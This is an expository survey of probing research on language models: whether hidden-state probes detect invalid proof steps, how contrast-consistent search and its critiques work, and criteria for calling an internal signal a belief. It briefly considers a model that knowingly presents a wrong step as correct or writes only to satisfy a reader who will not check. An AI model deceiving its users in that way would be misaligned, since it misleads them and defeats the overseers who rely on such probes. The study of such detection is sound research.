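Even with perfect labels, failure to find the PIT step would be weak evidence about whether the model recognizes invalid steps. A trace can become unrecoverable at a true line, as may have happened in the attempt that lists examples. The best reachable value was also usually low just before the PIT step, so in many traces the chance of success had been shrinking for some time and no single step ruined a promising attempt. And a rollout counts as a success if its final answer is right, even if its argument is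 invalid.

### Right answers and bad arguments

Reasoning models often reach a tentative answer and then keep reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers are correct. They found that the probes were well calibrated and that using the probe's score to stop the model early saved many tokens. Without early stopping, the models went on rechecking answers that were already right, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as poor use of the information the models have. Predicting whether an intermediate answer is correct is closer to recognizing an error than predicting failure from the first four tokens, because there is already an answer to assess. But the probe's score applies only to the answer, not to the steps that led to it.

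The difference matters in a third attempt at the theorem, which reaches a true conclusion through an invalid proof. The proof again uses the false step that 12 divides n, derives from it that 144 divides n², and then derives that 36 divides n² because 36 divides 144.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested models on solutions like this, which have the right answer but flawed reasoning. They made the flaws by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling or deleting steps, or substituting a circular argument. Claude Fable 5 did best of nine large reasoning models, grading 83.4 percent of these solutions as flawed, compared with only 51.6 percent for GPT 5. All nine scored above 90 percent when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong.

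Sun and colleagues then probed four open models. Their main results are for GPT-OSS-20B, and they read its hidden state at the end of the solution, before the model began to grade it. They trained a probe on sound solutions that the model later approved and flawed solutions that it later rejected. The probe was right about 89 percent of the time on new solutions of these two kinds, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model approved.

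That drop alone proves little, because the probe could have learned to predict the verdict the model was about to give, which matched the truth in every training example. Such a probe would be wrong whenever the model was fooled. But Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on data that included the flawed solutions the model had approved, correctly labelled, and it stayed near chance on them. A linear probe could not tell these solutions from sound ones, at least at that token. This supports the view that the model did not know the solutions were flawed, since if it had known and misreported, its hidden states would contain some sign of the flaw.

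The models also graded the argument partly by whether it arrived at the right number. Sun and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the answer with those from a copy in which the answer was too large by 1, and left the reasoning unchanged. This turned between 52 and 86 percent of the mistaken approvals into rejections across the four models, which have up to 235 billion parameters.

These results may not extend to the line about n. Three of the four kinds of flaw involve missing or misplaced material rather than a false statement in the proof. The models were also grading solutions they had not written. Finally, the sign of a flaw might be clearer at the flawed step than at the end.

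### Labels for single steps

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to locate the first wrong step in solutions that had a label for each step. One of their two detectors measures how far each step's hidden state lies from the average of the correct steps in the same trace. It needs the labels to compute that average, so they present it as a measure of how much signal exists, not as a usable detector. It can still overstate the signal, because if only the first step of a trace is correct, that step is the average and its distance is zero whatever it contains.

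Their other detector reads only the hidden states. It beat earlier methods on material like its training data, but its performance fell sharply on other models and datasets. Alvarez and Baheri also labeled every step after the first error as incorrect, reasoning that it builds on a corrupted state. Under this labeling, the sound argument about 2 and 3 in the second attempt would count as wrong because it follows the false step. A detector can therefore score well on such labels by detecting an earlier error.

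The proof checker Lean offers stricter labels because it can accept a sound step even if that step leads to a failed proof. Labeling based on final answers or rollouts may mark the same step as unsound.

The label applies to the formal statement, however, and most proofs by language models are in ordinary mathematical prose. Someone, usually another model, has to translate them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe two ways in which Lean can then approve a bad step, and the third attempt at the theorem illustrates both:

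- The translation may cover too much. The proof goes from "12 divides n²" to "12 divides n" to "36 divides n²". If the translator asks Lean only whether the first claim implies the third, Lean will accept it, because that is the theorem, and the false link in the middle goes unchecked.
- The translation may change the claim. If it reverses the false step into "if 12 divides n, then 12 divides n²", Lean will accept that too.

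Wang and colleagues break proofs into smaller steps and count Lean's result only when a separate check finds the translation into Lean faithful. On 350 olympiad problems, this method found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4 percent of the time. The same language model did so 72.3 percent of the time when it judged the proofs directly.

Translation into Lean can also make a sound step look wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to label prose steps for training a verifier, gives an example from a proof that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. One step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but it gets an error label because the Lean version names the library's theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept. Standards for what counts as an error can also differ. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench,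 a common benchmark, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a model's hidden states using a proof checker's labels for the model's own steps. Ananthula and Kumarappan's Lean labels cover whole proofs, though. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compares a probe with a logic solver's verdicts on which statements in a problem can be proved, and finds that deeper models represent these verdicts more clearly. But the verdicts concern what follows from the problem, not whether a step the model has written is valid.

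Such a study could combine Lean's labels with Kirin's comparison. Researchers would have the model write several possible next steps for one unfinished formal proof, then use Lean to sort them into sound and unsound. Every step would then share the same theorem, difficulty and preceding text, and a sound step would count as sound even if it led nowhere. Researchers would have to exclude steps that fail only because of a misspelled name or faulty syntax, or the probe might learn to detect those mistakes instead. A probe that still ranked the sound steps higher would be responding to something about the step itself, though a careful reader might be able to see the same thing in the text.

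## Whether unsupervised probes can find what a model knows

A supervised probe learns whatever fits its labels. If the people who write the labels share a misconception, the best-fitting probe may detect that misconception. Nobody can label the steps of a proof that is too hard to check. A supervised probe may also have learned to detect errors from its labels, even if the model doesn't know it is wrong. A probe that found the same verdict without labels would therefore be better evidence that the verdict was already in the model.

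Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train an unsupervised probe. They note that training does not reward truth as such. A model that imitates human text may repeat common mistakes, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. Truth is still useful for predicting text, so the model may represent it anyway. They argue that truth has a structure few other features share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches the model's hidden states for a direction that has this structure.

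### How CCS works

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). One member of this contrast pair is true, but nobody has to say which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state. This normalisation is meant to remove the difference between the two words, so that the remaining difference is mostly about truth.
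4. Fit a probe p = sigmoid(w·h + b) that makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

5. Answer each question with the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), taking anything above 0.5 as yes.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The second term penalizes that probe by 0.25 for every pair, because the term is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero.

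The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent. They also describe a way to choose the "true" end without labels, using statements joined by "and".

The second term also means that we can't read the probe's output as the model's confidence. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of a probe that returns 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation. Its loss is 0.16, but would be only 0.0001 if it returned 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model is.

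### Accuracy without labels

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. These are the accuracies in percent for three of the models, with the mean over five. (They left the sixth, T0, out of the mean because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.)

| | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
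| Model's own answers, recalibrated | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

"Recalibrated" means that the model's threshold was moved until it gave each answer half the time. Without this step, the models' own answers averaged 62.8 percent. A new threshold therefore closes about half of the gap between the raw answers and CCS. The other 4 points come from information that CCS found in the hidden states and a new threshold could not recover. The direction also carried over to other datasets. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent on the other tasks, some of which used quite different answer words.

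To test whether CCS still works when a model gives false answers, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. A model that imitates its context should then answer wrongly too, even if it could otherwise answer correctly. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's recalibrated accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

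An unfamiliar kind of prompt may simply have confused the model, although it looks as if the model knew the answer and said something else. Burns and colleagues note that a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect. The result also depends on where the probe reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's hidden states, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as much as the model's own accuracy did. The information seems to have been lost before it reached the output, which fits a signal poorly connected to the output better than a knowing misreport. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

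### Why the loss does not single out truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a team mostly from Google DeepMind proved that truth is nothing special as far as this loss is concerned. Take any feature h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Define a probe by

p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h.

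The two terms of the loss are then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0, and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

where the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. It therefore has the lowest possible loss and answers "yes" exactly when the question has the feature.

Two questions are enough to show the problem. The answer to "If 7 divides n², must 7 divide n?" is yes, but the answer to the same question with 12 in place of 7 is no.

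| What the probe follows | 7: "Yes" | 7: "No" | 12: "Yes" | 12: "No" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth, reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resemblance to a familiar rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth for 7, unsure about 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The third probe labels the false claim about 12 as true, yet its loss is as low as that of the probe that gets both questions right. The fourth probe has the highest loss, even though it would be accurate for a model that knows the rule for primes and is unsure about 12.

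A second theorem covers probes whose loss isn't zero. Given any CCS probe and any set of answers, we can build another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. For each question where the probe's answer should change, we replace p(x+) with 1 − p(x+) and p(x−) with 1 − p(x−). This theorem needs a slightly corrected loss, since the original favours low outputs. (The best constant for the original loss is 0.4, not 0.5.)

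The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe can follow a feature only if the hidden states encode it in a suitable way, and most arbitrary features won't be. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the loss gives no reason to expect CCS to find truth rather than another feature encoded that way. What CCS finds must therefore depend on something else, such as which feature is most prominent, and experiments are needed to determine what.

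### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues used DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, which also need no labels. PCA finds the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two groups.

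In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive or negative. With the ordinary prompt, all three methods were good at telling which claim was true. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. For Chinchilla, accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many CCS probes, some with 100 percent accuracy, depending on the starting point.

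Both versions of a prompt end in the same added word, but the word doesn't cancel out when the probe compares them. It would if the hidden state were just the sum of a part for "positive" and a part for "Banana", so the model must also encode the combination in a way that a linear probe can pick up. The added word didn't always keep the probes from finding the right answer. PCA and k-means still found it when the task was to identify a text's topic, and the version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected throughout.

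Opinions are harder to keep out of a prompt than random words at its end. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's stated opinion but were poor at predicting the review's actual sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

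We can conclude only that these probes were not tracking the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have tracked only whether the last word of the prompt repeats the word in Alice's opinion. Since the prompt claims that everyone copies Alice, the probes may also have picked up the model's prediction of the next word.

A third experiment removed the repeated word. Alice correctly identified the topics of some example texts but gave wrong answers for those about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The model then received a new text she had not yet labeled. When the text was about a company, almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one. These probes differed only in their starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained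 T5.

The last change, to the wording of the prompt, is one a careful researcher might make anyway. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes for Chinchilla did badly with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic in the other two models. Without labels to show which prompt works best, we have no principled way to tell which one brings out what the model knows.

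### Sentences with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on a simpler change. They first rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised classifier for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters. They tested it on a topic left out of its training, scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", and on their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The accuracies in percent were:

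| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so the classifier did worse than chance on them. It must often have given a sentence and its negation similar scores, as Laubrock's probes did in two later models. The extra training included the original facts, without "not", and 550 negated sentences about companies. If the classifier had found the model's representation of truth, it should have done well after this training, but its accuracy was still 60 percent or below.

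CCS should be better suited to this test, because it learns from pairs of opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached very low losses, from 0.003 to 0.013, but their accuracy was 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average output of 0.968 and sentences with "not" an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss.

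Normalisation is supposed to prevent this. In a linear probe, it makes the average of w·h the same for both groups, at least on the training data. The figures above come from a small neural network, which can also use other differences between the groups, such as which numbers tend to rise and fall together. But Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results from the other designs they tried. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe seems to have found some other feature unrelated to truth.

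They doubt that a better normalisation would solve the problem, for a reason similar to Farquhar and colleagues' theorem. "This is true and commonly believed" and "this is false or not commonly believed" are also negations of each other, so their probabilities add up to 1. Requiring the probe's outputs to obey all the other laws of probability would exclude some rival features, but any coherent set of opinions would still pass, no matter whose they were.

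Labels don't fully solve this problem either. We can label only sentences whose truth is clear to us, and on those sentences "true" nearly coincides with "found in textbooks" and "accepted by scientists". A supervised probe could learn either of these instead of truth.

### When the search succeeds

None of these results shows that the models lack knowledge. They show that the search can return something else. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted Chinchilla's hidden states, the reviews formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group was divided again by the review's actual sentiment. The sentiment was still there but less prominent. (Their supervised probe also did well in every experiment, but they report its accuracy on its own training data, which is weak evidence.)

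Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied why CCS succeeds on some data. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 starting points for each of nine datasets. The probes were right 99 percent of the time on statements about cities. They averaged 54 percent on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and on a second dataset of this kind the results varied widely with the starting point.

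They then trained probes on each term of the loss alone, using five datasets on which CCS had done well. The accuracies in percent were:

| | Comparisons | Translations | Cities | Amazon reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 100 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 87 |
| Confidence term only | 100 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Consistency term only | 66 | 64 | 70 | 67 | 60 |

The probes did nearly as well without the consistency term, which expresses the logic of truth. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary most. In well-made pairs, the biggest difference is often between true and false. This explains why PCA, which uses no logic, almost matched CCS in Burns and colleagues' own tests (70.1 percent against 71.2), and why Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to give the same answers.

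CCS works when the members of each pair differ mainly in truth. Schouten and Bloem conclude that it is unreliable on datasets whose pairs fail to isolate one such difference. They propose measuring consistency relative to how much the hidden states vary along a direction, which gives about the same accuracy as CCS without depending on a random start. Although no one has to label answers, both methods still depend on human judgement, because someone has to construct pairs that differ in truth and little else, and judge whether they succeeded.

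### Attempts to narrow the search

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs into clusters by their hidden states and normalises each cluster separately to reduce the effect of distractors. If one cluster contains the prompts in which Alice says "positive", her opinion has roughly the same effect on all of them, so subtracting the cluster's average removes most of that effect. This can only work for distractors that the clustering picks out.

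Other researchers hope that combining several constraints will work where negation alone fails. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tries to label a whole dataset so that the labels don't contradict one another and the model can predict each label from the others. It has worked well on common benchmarks. As its developers expected, it fails when the model has no reason to prefer the intended concept. They tested this with pairs of poems, counting the one that mentioned the sun as better, and the method did no better than guessing. Truth is a far more natural concept than a preference for poems about the sun, but the method still depends on truth being more prominent than competing concepts.

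According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has suggested that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so we could list them all and pick out the model's own view. They reply that it would be useful for a model trained on the internet to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, though neither they nor Burns estimates how many truth-like features a model has.

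*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods under harder conditions on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One dataset labelled each statement for accuracy and for political leaning, which was unrelated to accuracy. The methods sorted the statements well by leaning when the prompt specified leaning, but badly by accuracy when it specified accuracy. In another test, the training examples were mostly or entirely correct, as they might be if we were looking for rare errors. In a third, solutions to mathematics problems were mixed with political value judgements, which a good method should give intermediate scores.

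No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The methods included CCS, PCA, and probes trained with labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they would also work on harder tasks. Combining easy labelled data with hard unlabelled data helped only partly, as did combining several unsupervised probes. CCS has trouble with value judgements because its loss penalises a score of 0.5 even when 0.5 is the right response.

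### Consistent directions in more capable models

The failures on negated sentences may come more from the models than from the probes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue this against Levinstein and Herrmann in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained supervised probes on sentences without "not" and tested them on the negations of the same sentences, for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the probe's AUROC was above 0.5.

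| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, both versions of each | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the choice of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues infer that these models, unlike weaker ones, represent truth in a consistent way that simple probes can find. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern, they also tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with its weights replaced by random numbers. On sentences about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 with the randomized one.

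The trend is good evidence that results depend on the model, but it does not answer much of Levinstein and Herrmann's case. An AUROC just above 0.5 is very weak evidence that a direction represents truth. The test was also easier, because the training sentences covered the same facts as the test sentences. Bao and colleagues did not test LLaMA 30b, and their probes used labels. If larger models have a clearer truth direction, CCS should be more likely to find it, but Canavan and colleagues found that unsupervised methods still miss it in a Llama 3.1 model when another feature is more prominent.

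Another of their results is relevant to the test with misleading prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five exam questions with answers before the question being tested. The probes performed almost the same on the final answer when three of the five earlier answers were wrong as when all five were right. At least in this case, the direction seems to respond to the answer itself rather than to the answers before it.

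Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether there is a single truth direction. They note that a model's training may support neither a statement nor its negation. To imitate this, they invented names and wrote sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then trained supervised probes on 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters to sort statements into true, false and neither.

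Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as one or the other, even when they could abstain. This is a serious fault in a probe that flags errors, because a high score could mean either that the model represents a statement as false or that it has no information about it, which are different explanations of why it asserted the statement. Probes trained on true, false and invented statements did much better. The best of them also generalized better to new topics, and steering along its "true" direction raised the probability of correct words more than that of random words.

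Invented names are a convenient but imperfect stand-in for missing knowledge, because a probe can detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar word without showing whether the model has a view on where it is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their substitutes need further checks, for instance with facts that became known only after the model's training.

They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Some of this may follow from the design. Suppose that on a plane the true statements lie at (1, 0), the false ones at (−1, 0) and the invented ones at (0, 1.73). True and false are then mirror images. But a direction that separates the true statements from both other groups has to point partly away from the invented ones, and so does the direction for the false statements. If we draw each direction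 from the midpoint of the other two groups, the cosine between them is −0.5, while opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. The result is therefore better evidence that invented statements about unknown things form their own group than that truth and falsehood are separate signals.

### Truth-like features and the false proof step

Suppose we trained a CCS probe on many pairs of the form "this step is correct" and "this step is incorrect", and it rated "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n" as incorrect. CCS doesn't use labels, so the probe could not have learned from them which symptoms go with errors. That would weaken the ignorance explanation but not rule it out, since the most prominent difference between steps might still be something like how unusual they are.

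Even if the feature matched the truth on every step we could check, it might represent which steps are valid, which steps a textbook would print, or which steps a careful mathematician would accept. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The three features agree on most steps, so neither labels nor consistency can separate them. They differ on errors that many people make, and the belief that divisibility by 12 works like divisibility by 7 could well be one of those.

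A model could also represent a mathematician's verdict on the step without adopting it, much as Chinchilla's hidden states reflected what Alice would answer. The probe would then correctly classify the step as false, and the model's stated 95 percent confidence could still be sincere. To rule this out, we would need to know which of these features the model relies on when it uses the step, for example to derive that 144 divides n².

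## What an internal signal must do to count as a belief

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask what a language model believes. In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction" (quoted in Herrmann and Levinstein). If he is right, no probe could show that a model believes a step in its proof is false, however accurately the probe detected errors.

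Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants rather than believing truths, yet we track the truth in at least some areas as a by-product. A model trained to predict text might likewise keep track of which statements are true because that helps it predict. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their earlier paper, opens with a scene by the writer Scott Alexander in which two angels discuss human chemists. One is impressed by what the chemists have realized, and the other objects that they are only relating the physical world to their own thoughts "in a mechanical way". Even if that description is accurate, the chemists still understand some chemistry.

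The reply rebuts an argument that language models lack beliefs, but it gives no argument that they have them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no internal state that works like a belief, and say that attributing beliefs to them would then be much less helpful.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and that the model uses with other information to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like.

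Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If beliefs help to explain why a model does well, most of them have to be true. Similarly, when we interpret someone who speaks an unknown language, we start with simple subjects, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. A correctness signal should therefore do well on easy steps, such as "since 12 divides n, 12 divides 2n", before we treat its score on a disputed step as a belief. Many of the signals in earlier sections would probably meet this condition, because an AUROC on labelled answers measures much the same kind of accuracy.

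But a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain this with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes on its hidden states classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. In principle, the hidden states might have contained only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules from its labels could have computed the board from that list. This is the ignorance explanation in another setting. The evidence against it is that when researchers edited the hidden states to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

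Coherence means that the verdicts fit together. A sentence should get the same verdict as its paraphrase and the opposite verdict from its negation. The signal should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If it comes in degrees, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. Suppose the signal gives a probability of 0.98 to the claim that 12 divides 6² but not 6. That claim implies that our proof step is false, so a coherent signal must give a probability of at least 0.98 that the step is false. A score of 0.9 falls a little short, which we could tolerate because people aren't perfectly coherent either. The model's stated 95 percent confidence in the step would be badly inconsistent with the 0.98.

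A signal that only forecasts failure would rate both the step and the opposite claim, that some n is not divisible by 12 although n² is, as probably wrong because the problem is hard. We could test for this by putting each claim at the same place in the same proof and running the probe on both. If the probe gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being wrong, the score can't be a belief about either. Passing this test would not be enough, because the CCS experiments showed that coherent features can have nothing to do with truth.

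Uniformity means that we can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. If one direction in the hidden states means "true" for cities and "false" for arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading. Correctness signals often do poorly on this criterion, since many of the probes in earlier sections lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of task. But the criterion is partly about what is useful to researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked the truth with a different mechanism for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. They also expect that better tools could find a consistent pattern where a single direction fails. For instance, Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex, perhaps because a model has to assess A and B before it can assess "A and B". A failure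 of uniformity therefore counts more against a particular probe than against the claim that the model has beliefs.

Use means that the model relies on the state as an agent relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and asks a model which to bring. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should recommend the umbrella. Suppose we edit its hidden state so that it represents the sentence as false, and it now recommends the newspaper because that gives some protection. The new answer is worse but makes sense given the false belief, so it is better evidence of use than a garbled answer would be.

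It is hard to predict how a model that uses an error signal will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its goals. True beliefs help an honest model and a deceptive one equally, but the two will say different things. If a model knowingly presents a wrong step as correct, the signal can't show up in that assertion, so we have to look for it in other behaviour, such as whether the model avoids building on the step or retracts it when challenged.

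*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) looks at the second of these. It finds that models fail to retract wrong answers that they "believe" to be correct, according to internal indicators of belief from earlier research, and that steering those indicators changes how often models retract. We would expect a belief to have this sort of effect. The finding also makes it less likely that a model is knowingly misreporting when it insists on an error, since the answers that models stand by tend to be those that the indicators classify as true. An exception would be a step that the model defends with 95 percent confidence while its internal state indicates that the step is false.

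### The criteria applied to real models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states and also on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer. Their findings were:

- Accuracy: large models were highly sensitive to whether a statement was true.
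- Use: steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards.
- Coherence: the models did moderately well, judging by calibrated probes and by how probes trained on one dataset did on another.
- Uniformity: probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, so a pattern of activations could qualify as a belief.

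The result on use matters most here because a good AUROC can't show that a model uses the signal. Moderate coherence is more of a problem. We can tolerate some incoherence when we ask whether a model has beliefs in general, but a claim about one proof step depends on that step's score, and an incoherent signal might give a paraphrase of the step a different score. The uniformity result suggests that one direction can work for many subjects if researchers fit it to many subjects, which is compatible with the failures of probes trained on only one subject.

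Even if a model passes all four tests, its correctness probe might detect something other than the belief-like state. Mendozza and Søgaard's directions concern truth, while a correctness probe predicts whether an answer or a trace will turn out wrong. On the line about n, a truth probe might rate the step as true while a correctness probe gives a 0.9 probability of failure. That would be evidence that the model believes the step and that something about the problem or the attempt predicts failure. To claim that the model believes its step is false, researchers need to show that the correctness signal and the belief-like state agree on confident errors, not just on average.

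### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson don't require any particular internal state for belief. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for those actions to promote those goals. We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together. If a model wants to write a valid proof and uses its step to derive that 144 divides n², it believes the step. If it only wants to satisfy a reader who won't check, it could write the same derivation while believing the step is false. One proof isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the model's behaviour in many situations might be.

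Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient.

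They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For decision j, their formula is

log-odds(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ · log-odds(z), with bⱼ > 0,

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises, and aⱼ and bⱼ determine where its chance of saying yes passes one half. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers had no common source, the predictions would fail.

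For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs correctly, on a measure that extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two subject areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. The nine models included GPT-5.6 Terra, which is closer to the current frontier than the models in most of the probe experiments.

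The same method could test our invented model without a probe. Suppose we tell it that missing a false step costs r times as much as an unnecessary check, and that it believes with probability p that the step is false. Moving on has an expected cost of r·p, and checking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Checking is the better choice if

r·p > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1 / (r + 1).

With r = 2, a model should check its step when p, the probability that the step is wrong, is above one third. A model that is really 95 percent sure of its step has p = 0.05 and should move on, while a model with p = 0.9 should check. If a model states that it is 95 percent sure and still checks at r = 2, its decision contradicts its statement. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r and presented each choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs and as a bet. Weaker models often behaved differently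 depending on the presentation. For instance, some required a higher probability before they took a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

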